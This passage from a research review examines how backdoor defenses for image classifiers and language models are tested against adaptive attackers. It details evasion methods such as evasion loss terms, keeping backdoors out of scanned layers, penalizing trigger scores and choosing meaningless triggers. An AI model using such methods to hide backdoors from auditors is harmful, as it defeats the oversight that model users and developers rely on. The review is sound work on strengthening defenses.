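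In the gray-box test, the attacker optimized the noise on ResNet-18, and the defender used a different architecture, VGG-16. The ASR stayed below 9% for all seven attacks. Pan and colleagues infer that a defender can reduce the risk considerably by keeping the architecture secret. But the architecture is a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's principle, because only a handful of architectures are in common use and an attacker could optimize the noise against several at once.

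### Two attacks that may have missed

A poisoned image must pass two checks to enter the CLIP-guided defense's clean set. It must not be among the 20% of images whose labels CLIP scores as least plausible, or among the 20% that the network has learned fastest by the fifth epoch.

CLIP's weights are public, so the attacker doesn't need a surrogate for this check. They could adjust each poisoned image until it passes CLIP's check with the false label, which is an ordinary adversarial-example attack on a fixed model. Xu and colleagues didn't try this. One of their attacks instead blends images from two classes and labels the result as a third. It failed, as an attacker who understood the check could have predicted. They explain that CLIP confuses the two blended classes with each other and still rates the third label as unlikely.

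Fooling CLIP may not be enough to defeat the defense. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues used a CLIP model with a backdoor that had the same trigger and target class as the poisoned data. CLIP should then have accepted the false labels, but the ASR was only 0.1%, because the network still learned the BadNets trigger suspiciously fast. But the defense failed completely against the existing BPP attack on a dataset of house numbers, where CLIP's accuracy was only 13.4%. This suggests testing the defense against BPP's trigger combined with noise that fools CLIP.

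The decoy-shortcut result, a drop in ASR from 99.99% to 0%, is the most striking in the table but may be the least informative. The attacker searches for noise while training a surrogate, for ten epochs with three gradient steps each. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports an ASR of 99.99% and a clean accuracy of 88.2% for "the model", then a clean accuracy of 94.5% with the defense. The low accuracy of 88.2% would make sense if it came from the briefly trained surrogate.

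The paper attributes the 0% to the optimized triggers losing their effect on a network retrained from new random weights. If so, they might also fail on an ordinary network without the extra branch, in which case the defense would deserve no credit for the drop. Training an ordinary network on the same poisoned data would settle this, but the paper doesn't say whether the 99.99% comes from such a run.

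A second attack in the paper tried to keep the surrogate's extra branch from learning the trigger. It partly worked on the surrogate, where the ASR was 99.8% in the main network and 55.6% in the branch. When the defender trained a new network, the branch absorbed the poisoned images anyway and the ASR was 0.01%, which is at least direct evidence that the evasion didn't carry over.

### Later tests of ASD

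ASD did much worse in later papers than in its own, and the attacks that beat it weren't designed to do so. Xu and colleagues ran eleven existing attacks against it on CIFAR-10. The ASR was 2.1% for BadNets and 5.3% for the blended attack, but above 99% for three others, including BPP and SIG, a clean-label attack from 2019.

Gao and colleagues' own experiments may explain why. When they added three poisoned images to the 100 clean ones that ASD starts with, the blended attack's ASR was only 0.8%. With four, it was 99.9%. The early clean pool therefore seems to be the weak point, but their adaptive attack targeted stage 3, which mainly serves to recover clean accuracy. An attacker can't choose the starting images, but SIG's poisoned images have correct labels, so they could plausibly have a low loss early on and enter the pool that way. Gao and colleagues tested one clean-label attack, which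 ASD stopped, but they poisoned 25% of the target class, while Xu and colleagues used a rate of 50%.

On CIFAR-100, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports an average ASR of 55% for ASD over five attacks, and 92.8% for the plain blended attack. This comparison may be unfair to ASD, because the paper gives it one clean starting image per class (0.2% of the training data). Gao and colleagues had already found that one per class was too few on CIFAR-10, where the blended attack had an ASR of 99.1% in that setting.

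Both later papers proposed their own defenses, which left little incentive to tune ASD carefully. Even so, the CIFAR-10 results suggest that surviving an attack labeled "adaptive" was easier than surviving a good selection of older attacks.

### When "adaptive" is only a name

The word "adaptive" causes confusion because it has become part of the names of particular attacks. Adaptive-Blend, for example, is adaptive only against the cluster-based filters it was built to evade. Against any other kind of defense, it is a static attack like BadNets unless the attacker changes it.

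*LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) presents a "defense against adaptive backdoor attacks" and tests it on three attacks that predate it: TaCT, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. LFPD finds the ten sharpest corners in every training image and counts how many match between two images. Images that share a trigger tend to have more matching corners, so LFPD adds a term to the training loss that pulls their latent representations together. The poisoned images then form a group that stands out from the clean ones. LFPD detected all the poisoned images in all three attacks and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the clean ones.

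Guo and colleagues adapted the defense to the attacks, which is the reverse of what the title suggests. An attacker who had read about LFPD would try a trigger without corners, such as a gradual change in brightness across the image, but they didn't test one.

They also made the benchmark easier by measuring the ASR with the weaker training trigger, although they mention that a stronger trigger would raise the ASR. They set each detector's threshold where it best separated poisoned from clean images, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which images were poisoned.

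A defense's results against the same attack can differ between papers. In Qi and colleagues' tests, confusion training caught at least 94% of Adaptive-Blend's mislabeled poisoned images. When Guo and colleagues ran it, it caught only 79% and wrongly flagged 59% of the clean images. Guo's group used another type of network and larger images, which may account for the difference.

Adaptive-Blend is still useful as a low-effort first test, but a paper that uses it should say which defenses the attack was built to beat and shouldn't count it as its adaptive test.

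### What others can do with a failed attack

Expecting inventors to find the best attack on their own method would be unfair, but even a weak attempt gives other researchers somewhere to start if the inventors publish the details. Pan and colleagues could have reported only the 3.2% they got after adding unlearning, but they also published the 58.3%, which shows where ASSET is vulnerable.

Gao and colleagues likewise give their objective, the limits on the trigger and the results at four trigger strengths, and they explain why the attack failed. They think a trigger optimized on one network looks clean on that network but not on the many intermediate versions that ASD produces during training. They also suspect ASD's heavy data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, helps destroy the trigger.

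If they are right, the explanation suggests a better attack. The attacker could train several surrogates with ASD, save them at different epochs, and look for a trigger that works on all of them after augmentation. The search should favor triggers whose poisoned images enter the clean pool in stage 1. Gao and colleagues released their code and report that a full ASD run on CIFAR-10 takes about 2.8 hours, so ten surrogates would take a little over a day.

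## Detectors for language-model backdoors (2025 and 2026)

People often use language models that somebody else trained, so many backdoor detectors for these models examine the finished weights. These detectors have to withstand an attacker who controls the training and can test a model before releasing it.

### Changing only the training settings

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025, ran a mild test of three such detectors. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and trained it to classify either film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each kind of backdoor at three intensities:

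- **Moderate** training, the default, poisons 3% of the examples and stops once the ASR reaches 70%.
- **Aggressive** training uses five times the learning rate and continues for 200 epochs.
- **Conservative** training poisons 0.5% of the examples, halves the learning rate and stops at the same ASR as moderate training.

Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, adapt trigger inversion to text. The third is a meta-classifier trained on 100 example models. Like the Exness detector from the Trojan Detection Challenge, it uses summary statistics of each layer's weights. On a standard set of 140 models from the TrojAI program, the three detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models.

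Aggressive and conservative training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the worst case, the meta-classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

Aggressive training evades detectors by making the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, like the trigger-specific attacks on Neural Cleanse, and by moving the weights far from those of the models the meta-classifier was trained on. With conservative training, the backdoor is only just strong enough to work. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could find the trigger and still not flag it.

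This is a weaker test than a defense-aware attack. Yan and colleagues chose the aggressive recipe with trigger inversion in mind, but they didn't use any detector's score to pick the settings, and they didn't add an evasion term to the loss. An attacker with a copy of the detector could train models with many settings and release one that the detector classified as clean. The detectors' failures on this weaker test are informative, but success would have been little evidence that they could withstand such an attacker.

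Yan and colleagues also didn't test how a defender might respond. They suggest training meta-classifiers on models of varied training intensity, which might recover much of the loss. Some of their results are weak evidence about evasion. PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review backdoors even after moderate training, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

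*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a new detector and a series of attacks on it by increasingly well-informed attackers. The detector identifies part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the public base model it came from, and six ordinary fine-tunes of that base.

In the test backdoors, a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. When the prompt starts with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user. The training data also contains decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which don't change the answer, so a detector can't succeed just by flagging any unusual prefix.

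The main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words). If fine-tuning taught the model to react to one token, the matrices that process this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The detector measures this as follows:

1. Take layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each has two groups of matrices that receive a token's representation, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part, which makes ten *sites*. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's weights to get ΔW for each matrix.
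2. Run the base model once to find x(k), the typical input that token *k* produces at each site.
3. For each site, average the length of ΔW·x(k) over the matrices. This gives σ(k), the strength with which the change in weights acts on the token.
4. Compute σ(k) for pairs of clean fine-tunes as well, and take its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k). The token's score is z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
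5. Give each token its highest score over the ten sites. Return the top token that consists of at least three letters.

Step 4 is needed because every fine-tune of the same base model acts strongly on many of the same tokens. In an invented example, "the" has σ = 8.0, with a clean mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while "ledger" has σ = 3.0, with a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. "Ledger" scores 10 and "the" only 0.2, although the σ of "ledger" is lower. In one comparison on three backdoors, Khilar's method recovered all three triggers with this step and none without it.

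Khilar fixed the scoring method in writing before testing it on new triggers. The method returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, which has a considerably different architecture. But the 14 models have only six different triggers among them, and even 14 independent successes would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 19%.

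### Five attackers

The next table lists the main attackers by what they know. All of them choose the trigger and control the training.

| The attacker knows | The attacker's aim | Triggers recovered | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | Plant a working backdoor | 14 of 14 | None |
| That it reads early layers | Keep the backdoor out of layers 0–5 | 12 of 14 | None |
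| That unchanged layers look odd | Also make layers 0–5 look normally trained | 10 of 12 | None in these models |
| Where the scan ends | Keep the backdoor out of layers 0–12 and fill those layers with harmless changes | 0 of 16 | None with one kind of filler |
| The formula for the score | Lower the trigger's score during training | 0 of 2 | None |

When the attacker left layers 0–5 unchanged, the trace of the trigger moved to layers 6 and 8, which the detector still scans. The two models that the detector missed had the same trigger, "Pelican dossier:", and were trained with different seeds. The attacker in the third row evaded detection with the same two models, so that row adds little independent evidence.

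Khilar also chose the scan range knowing where the trace would move. Earlier versions of the detector chose which layers to read based on the suspect model's weights. One started at the first layer that had changed, and it recovered nothing once the attacker disguised the unchanged layers. Another ignored layers that had changed less than in clean models, but an attacker could adjust the size of the changes. The fixed range came afterwards, so the attack in the second row is static against the final detector. Khilar acknowledges that the range is fitted to that attack and that he has not yet run a clean test, with new attacks built after the final rule.

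The attacker in the fourth row exploits the end of the range. When layers 0–12 are unchanged, the detector moves on to later layers and recovers 4 of 8 triggers, but when the attacker fills those layers, the detector stays in the early layers and finds none. The 16 models in this test cover every combination of four triggers, two seeds and two kinds of filler.

Khilar is inconsistent about how likely this evasion is to destroy the attacker's own backdoor. Some passages give even odds, because filling the layers with changes copied from a clean model destroyed 4 of 8 backdoors. But random noise of the same size destroyed none of 8, and an attacker who tests the model before releasing it would choose the noise.

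Scanning more layers didn't solve the problem. The trace was still there, but other layers scored higher by chance. Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each site's scores by the highest score a clean model produced there, but that cut recovery of *ordinary* backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8.

The last attacker adds an evasion term that penalizes the trigger's score, and needs only the published formula and the public base model. Khilar tested this attack on two triggers at four penalty strengths. At every strength, recovery fell from both triggers to neither, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at 88%. Khilar ran only one seed for each combination, so how often the attack works in general is unknown.

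### A trace that the backdoor doesn't need

Another of Khilar's experiments suggests why evasion did not weaken the backdoor. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values removed the trace but left the ASR at 97%. In another model, the detector still identified the trigger after camouflage had destroyed the backdoor. So the score, like that of the invented noise detector, measures something a backdoor does not need in order to work.

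In all eight penalized models, the trigger still ranked first at one or more individual sites and lost first place only when the detector combined the sites. Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each site, ten in all, but hasn't measured how many false leads this would produce on clean models. The list might also miss one of the two triggers, because the site Khilar names for that trigger is in layer 12, outside the usual range. An attacker who knew about the list could also try to keep the trigger off it.

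An auditor can also use the highest score to flag a model as backdoored, without trying to identify the trigger. In a run with 50 suspects, this method flagged every backdoored model, including those from the freezing and filling attacks. Khilar doesn't mention the penalty attack in describing that run. The method also initially flagged two of six clean models, because they were trained at a lower learning rate than the auditor's reference models. Khilar removed these false alarms by rescaling the weight changes, but Yan and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of training settings should be tested on more than six clean models.

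It is hard to know how much of this applies to the language models people use. The largest model Khilar tested with the final method has 0.5 billion parameters. All the backdoors have the same effect on the same synthetic task, and the trigger appears in 12.5% of the training examples, a very high share. The token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) stay fixed during training. Most of the adaptive results come from one or two seeds. Khilar also cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion.

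### A detector that keeps its data secret

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested their detector on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Unlike Khilar's detector, theirs runs the suspect model. The defender takes a public model, the *anchor*, and trains it on about 10,000 harmless prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. The prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trained copy should learn the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its backdoor. The defender then scores new prompts by how much the two models differ:

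s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where *h* is the activation vector at the last token of the prompt and the sum runs over the layers. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the vectors.

The defender doesn't have to guess the exact trigger, because related prompts can also score high. In the main example, the backdoor makes the model reply with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that triggers the backdoor. Across eight backdoored models, the detector ranked relevant groups well above chance. The test was somewhat easier than a real audit, because the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand.

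The adaptive attacker knows the method and controls the suspect model's data, loss and training, but doesn't know the defender's harmless prompts or random seed. The attacker therefore uses the untrained anchor as a stand-in for the defender's copy and adds an evasion term that pulls the suspect model's activations toward the anchor's. One version applies this term only to near misses (prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't fire the backdoor), and the other also applies it to ordinary prompts. Each cell below gives the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor fires, then the Harry Potter group's z-score and its rank among the 518 groups.

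| Strength of the evasion term | Near misses only | Near misses and ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 3.24 / 1st | 100% / 3.24 / 1st |
| 10 | 43% / 3.12 / 9th | 48% / 1.64 / 31st |
| 25 | 44% / 2.94 / 14th | 31% / 2.06 / 22nd |
| 50 | 35% / 2.40 / 16th | 13% / 0.91 / 86th |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. The table supports a weaker claim, that hiding the backdoor makes it much less reliable. At a strength of 10 in the right-hand column, the group's z-score is 1.64, just below the 1.645 they use to mark the top 5%, and the backdoor still fires on almost half of triggered prompts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can make five has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. However, an auditor might well read 31 groups of prompts, and other groups might still reveal the backdoor.

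Much stronger attacks may also exist. A stronger penalty didn't always lower the z-score, which suggests the results depend partly on chance or on incomplete training. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one backdoor and call their analysis preliminary.

An attacker might do better by choosing a trigger with no meaning. The method works best when the trigger has a meaning, because related prompts then exist. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect it to find an arbitrary memorized string from ordinary prompts alone. In two models with such triggers, requests for dangerous help still scored high, so an auditor would have been warned that something was wrong but wouldn't have learned the string.

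### Are the prompts and the seed fair secrets?

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep a random seed secret if it is drawn anew for every audit. The harmless prompts can also be kept secret if the defender takes a fresh sample from a large collection each time. Haselhorst and colleagues drew theirs from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, so a defender could do this with little effort.

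Even if it is fair to keep the defender's prompts and seed secret, doing so may add little protection, because an attacker can rehearse with similar prompts and other seeds. The attacker in the test never did this, so the experiment can't show how much the secrecy contributes. To measure that, a test could compare an attacker who has only the anchor, one who rehearses with other prompts, and one who has the defender's exact prompts and seed. If the last two did about equally well, the secrecy would be adding little or nothing.

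A fixed list of the 518 groups used for scoring is easy to reuse across audits, but an attacker who obtained it would know exactly where the auditor looks. This concern doesn't apply to Khilar's penalty attack, because the attack doesn't use any of the auditor's private models.

### What TrojAI tested

TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, used secrecy for a different purpose, to prevent developers from solving its test by hand. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Research teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, and NIST ran them on models the teams couldn't see. These tests don't show whether a detector would work against an attacker who has a copy of it.

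The evaluators changed their attacks between rounds. In an early round for large language models, a poisoned model was trained on its trigger phrase so often that it would complete the phrase from the first word. Given "mercury", for example, it continued with "laboratory thermometer". This made the backdoors very easy to detect. In a later design, the trigger made the model answer the question and then advertise an invented product. The evaluators were responding to a general weakness in their backdoors, not optimizing a backdoor against a particular detector.

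Reese and colleagues treat adaptive attackers mostly as a problem for future research. They warn that attackers could evade weight analysis by spreading a backdoor over several layers or adding noise. They also point out that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, which an adaptive attacker might avoid. In their conclusions, they write that the program's work on advanced attacks "was limited" and call for defenses against adaptive triggers. The program's best scores, including AUROCs of 100% for language models, therefore come from tests against attackers who hadn't adapted to the winning detectors.

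The scores could be fragile even without such an attacker. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors were extremely sensitive to learning rates and the number of epochs, which agrees with Yan and colleagues' findings. The program also tested detectors on models that NIST had left out of the official rounds because their backdoors, which were not designed to evade detection, were too unreliable. For question-answering models, the median drop in AUROC was less than 5 points. For large language models, four detectors with an AUROC of 100% on the official test gave very different results on a set of 12 such models, and the worst did little better than guessing.

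## Why many defenses were tested only against unaware attackers

Nobody built TrojAI's backdoors to evade the winning detectors, and many published defenses have also never been tested against an attacker who knew about them. The number is less clear, because the largest survey of defense papers gives two incompatible answers.

### How many papers leave the test out

Abad and colleagues read 183 defense papers from nine leading conferences and recorded whether each one tested its defense against an adaptive attacker. They report that about 58% of the papers consider such an attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences), which leaves roughly 77 that don't. Yet they write in their introduction that defenses are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers".

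The two statements contradict each other unless "adaptive" means something different in each, which it may. In another passage, Abad and colleagues mention adaptive attacks alongside clean-label ones as examples of stealthy triggers, which few papers use. They may also have meant that *good* adaptive tests are rare, but they didn't measure how good the tests were. The 58% comes from a count, so it is the better guide to how many papers address the issue at all.

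They don't break the 58% down by year, so it isn't clear whether the practice is spreading. The figure mostly describes recent work, since 135 of the 181 papers they list by year and conference appeared between 2023 and 2025, and seven appeared before 2021. They describe their spreadsheet of the 183 papers as public, though a footnote promises the code and additional results only after acceptance.

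The gap of 12 percentage points between the two kinds of conference is small in absolute terms. Only 48 of the 181 papers come from security conferences, so the gap amounts to about six papers.

Counting papers that "consider" an adaptive attacker also doesn't measure how strong their attacks were. The count could include both a paper that runs the complete defense while searching for poison that beats it and a paper that only reruns Adaptive-Blend against a defense it was never designed to beat. Many of the adaptive tests that inventors ran on their own defenses were weak, so the share of backdoor defenses with an *informative* adaptive test is probably well below 58%, but nobody has measured it.

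In more than 3,000 experiments, Abad and colleagues ran five published attacks (BadNets, the blended attack, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus) without adapting any of them to the defense under test, so they didn't fill this gap themselves. Their introduction mentions results against "adaptive, stealthy attacks", but the tests were static by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's definition.

### Researchers knew about the problem

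Ignorance explains little of this. The inventors of fine-pruning attacked their own method in 2018, and two papers criticized the lack of adaptive tests in 2020. Veldanda and Garg listed it as one of three common pitfalls in defense papers. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, which introduced a software platform for comparing attacks and defenses, complained that evaluations often assume static attacks. (They gave fine-pruning as an example, which is only half fair.)

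Few researchers have said why they or others do not test defenses against attackers who know them, so the explanations below combine a few stated reasons with a good deal of inference.

### No standard attack to start from

Veldanda and Garg concede that an adaptive attack "is not always easy to design" and ask authors only for a reasonable attempt. The difficulty they describe is a plausible reason why many defenses were tested only against unaware attackers. Someone testing an adversarial-example defense can modify a standard gradient attack. Backdoor defenses measure very different symptoms, such as clusters, small masks or unusual neurons, so a tester may have to design a new attack for each one.

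But Pang and colleagues got quite far with a single starting point. They took IMC, an attack that optimizes the trigger and the model together, and adapted it to four defenses of different kinds:

| Defense | How it works | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold projection | Shrinks and rebuilds each input with an autoencoder (a network that compresses and restores images), which blurs the trigger | Trains a surrogate autoencoder and optimizes the trigger on images that have passed through it |
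| Adversarial retraining | Trains the model to resist small changes to its inputs, treating triggers as one such change | Trains the backdoored model to resist such changes from the start, so that retraining has little left to alter |
| STRIP | Mixes each input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same | Adds images with a faded trigger and their correct labels, so that the trigger stops working in a mixture |
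| ABS | Looks for single neurons that push the output toward one class | Adds the cost function from ABS to the training loss |

The adapted attack did better than the original against all four defenses. With a 6 × 6 trigger, adaptation raised the attack success rate (ASR) against manifold projection by 80% and lowered STRIP's detection rate for triggered inputs by more than 85 percentage points.

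The lack of a ready-made attack is a weak excuse for not testing against an aware attacker who controls training, because the tester can usually turn whatever the defense measures into a loss term that trains the model to evade it. It is a better excuse when the attacker can only poison the data and can't change the loss.

### The cost of training models

The experiments by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing time across 2,798 runs, or about an hour and a half per run. They used up the annual allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, and some runs on ImageNet-1K hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours.

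At that rate, an adaptive search could take about 30 days of computing for one defense. This assumes a poison-only attacker who tries 100 versions of the poison and tests each on five surrogates, running the full defense every time, for a total of 500 runs. Repeating the search for all 15 defenses in the survey would take well over a year. The search would be faster on small images, since the average includes ImageNet-1K.

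Testing against an adaptive attack takes extra compute, but that doesn't explain why researchers cut this test and not some other. According to Abad and colleagues, defense papers typically use three datasets, up to five attacks and five or six older defenses for comparison. Three datasets, four attacks and six defenses (the new one and five older ones) give 72 combinations for a single network architecture. Dropping two of the older defenses would free 24 runs for an adaptive attack. More than 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, where training takes little compute. An attacker who adds an evasion term may need only one longer training run per model.

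Outsiders who want to run the missing test also need the defense's code, and about a fifth of the 183 papers came without any. Veldanda and Garg could test ABS against only one of their attacks, because its inventors had released it as a finished program that worked only with CIFAR-10 and one network architecture.

For large language models, the case is stronger. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks against these models has become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They compare six research areas on seven kinds of difficulty, and poisoning and backdoors is the only area with all seven. They give several reasons:

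- A classifier backdoor has a clear goal, one wrong label. A language-model backdoor might aim at something vague, such as spreading misinformation, and the developer may be training the model *not* to do it.
- Developers train these models in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one.
- Researchers have no good definition of an effective poison, and no way to optimize one.
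- A careful experiment needs models trained from scratch with and without the poison, and a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

These reasons apply to attackers who poison the data for a leading model, but less so to attackers who fine-tune a small public model, as in Khilar's tests, which included adaptive attacks. They also can't explain the gaps in research on image classifiers, which most of the 183 papers study. Rando and colleagues themselves say that many evaluations lacked rigor even on the older, simpler problems.

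### Threat models that exclude the attack

Researchers who propose a defense also write its threat model, so they decide which attacks to consider. They sometimes have good reason to exclude one, as the inventors of the first data filters did when they left out attackers who control training. But researchers have no common threat model to check such choices against. Abad and colleagues did not use a single threat model in their experiments because each defense came with its own assumptions.

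It is well documented that threat models vary, but the idea that authors use them to avoid adaptive tests is an inference, and it could explain only some of the omissions. Even if a paper excludes attackers who control training, an attacker who can only poison data may have read the paper. Reading it requires no access to the victim's computers, so a threat model that excludes this attacker needs a separate justification.

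### Benchmarks with fixed attacks

A benchmark makes static tests easy to run. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) combined eight attacks with nine defenses, plus a run without any defense, on four datasets and five network architectures at five poisoning rates. That gives 8 × 10 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 8,000 results. They chose classic methods, or recent ones from leading venues, that were easy to implement and reproduce. They left out methods with many steps and settings because the results would be hard to reproduce.

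These rules make sense for a benchmark, but they make adaptive attacks hard to include. An attack built to beat one defense doesn't fit in a table that pairs every attack with every defense, and it often has several steps, such as training a surrogate, running a copy of the defense and searching for poison.

BackdoorBench also keeps each attack's settings mostly fixed. For example, the standard BadNets trigger is a white 3 × 3 square (larger on one dataset), and the standard blended attack uses Hello Kitty at 20% opacity. In the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu and colleagues say they didn't tune each method separately because a full search would take too much computing power and could make the comparison unfair, since users wouldn't know which settings to choose in practice.

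The fairness argument for fixed settings applies to defenses but not to attacks. A defender has to choose settings without knowing the attack, but an attacker who has a copy of the defense can try many settings and use whichever one gets through. Fixing the attack's settings therefore probably makes defenses look better than they are.

Benchmarks can include attacks that adapt to a defense. Two of the eight attacks in TrojanZoo can do so, while Pang and colleagues note that TrojAI's fixed attacks don't allow such tests. BackdoorBench includes BadNets and the blended attack, the two that defense papers use most, but it is hard to tell how much it influenced later papers, since Wu and colleagues chose classic attacks partly because they were already popular.

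### Old comparisons and pressure to publish

According to Abad and colleagues, none of the five attacks that defense papers use most often is newer than 2021, and the same is true of the defenses they most often use for comparison. This reliance on older work may sustain itself. Researchers who propose a new defense want to show that it beats earlier ones, and the easiest way is to run the attacks from the earlier papers. If they design an attack for the new defense, they have no earlier results to compare with theirs.

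Abad and colleagues also blame pressure to publish quickly, and Wu and colleagues list the rapid development of new methods as a possible reason for limited evaluations. Neither group has data on authors' motives. The number of papers at the conferences surveyed grew from three in 2020 to 51 in 2023, but growth alone doesn't show that authors rushed their evaluations.

Inventors of a defense have an incentive to leave out strong attacks, because a successful attack makes their paper harder to publish, while omitting it hurts them only if a reviewer asks for it. Adaptive tests should therefore be more common where reviewers demand them. The higher share at security conferences is consistent with this, although six papers are weak evidence.

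In adversarial-example research, adaptive tests became the norm within about two years, after Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken a series of published defenses. Reviewers' expectations probably changed more in that time than the difficulty of the attacks did. But an adaptive attack on a finished model takes less computation than one that requires retraining, so pressure from reviewers might achieve less in backdoor research.

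### Defenses that fail before anyone adapts

Critics of a defense sometimes skip the adaptive attack with good reason, because a much simpler test already breaks the defense. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, found such failures in three well-known detectors. Most of their tests changed only the task, the network or the training settings.

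Their simplest example is Neural Cleanse on a model with two classes. The detector finds one mask for each class, with sizes t₁ and t₂. The median is halfway between them, so both masks are the same distance from it:

|t₁ − median| = |t₂ − median| = |t₂ − t₁| / 2

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of these two equal distances, so it has the same value. The anomaly index is therefore

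index = (|t₂ − t₁| / 2) / (1.4826 × |t₂ − t₁| / 2) = 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

whatever the masks look like. Neural Cleanse raises an alarm only above 2, so it can never flag a two-class model. No attacker has to do anything to bring this about.

Qiu and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse on four large networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, with a trigger covering 3.5% of the image. In only one of the eight cases did it classify both the clean and the backdoored model correctly. It missed the backdoor in five cases, and in the other two it flagged the clean model as well. (With one clean and one backdoored model per case, these results give only a rough idea of the error rates.)

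The other two detectors, ABS and MNTD, failed under different conditions. ABS missed backdoors created by poisoning 11% of the training data, even though the triggers worked more than 99% of the time. MNTD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers fell to nearly 50% when the clean test models were trained for eight epochs instead of four.

This explains why critics could stop early, but it doesn't excuse the inventors. It also suggests that better static tests would have exposed some weak defenses before anyone designed an attack against them. Qiu and colleagues call it "unsurprising" that adaptive attacks are so hard to defeat. If many researchers share this view, they may consider losing to an adaptive attacker normal and not worth reporting, though that is speculation.

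### What static tests are good for

A static test can show with little effort that a defense fails. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets still had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 after they applied a data filter called incompatibility clustering. They used the filter's default settings, so tuning might have helped, but there was little point in building a more sophisticated attack before finding out. They warn that a defense that works against difficult attacks may not work against easy ones, and recommend testing both.

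Static attacks also allow fair comparisons. If every inventor designs a different adaptive attack, a low ASR may mean a good defense or a weak attack, so readers can't rank the defenses. When the attacks, data and networks are the same, readers can at least see which defense does better under those conditions. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists the shortage of such common tests as an open problem and also calls for more tests that take the attacker into account.

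A large set of static results can help someone design an adaptive attack. Wu and colleagues found that under some defenses the attack success rate first rises and then collapses as the attacker adds poison, and the pattern held across five random seeds. An attacker facing one of those defenses should use less poison. They also found that ABL, which always treats 1% of the training images as poisoned, gives very unstable results at low poisoning rates, so those rates would be a good place for an attacker to start searching.

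The most common argument for static tests is that real attackers may not be sophisticated. Someone who poisons web pages might copy BadNets from a public code library and never read a paper about defenses. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence either way. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organizations had heard of adversarial examples but lacked tools to deal with them, and one respondent said such attacks looked "futuristic". However, the survey was about altered inputs rather than backdoors, and it covered companies' concerns, which are not evidence of what attackers can do.

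Whether a static test is enough depends on what the authors want to claim. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons to evaluate a defense, including protecting a system from a real attacker and measuring progress in machine learning. Rando and colleagues ask authors to say whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to understand how attacks work, and they distinguish average-case progress from worst-case progress. A static test can support a claim about attackers who reuse known methods, who may be many of the people that a company filtering scraped data needs to stop. A static test is much weaker evidence for a public scanner, since attackers can run the scanner on a backdoored model before uploading it.
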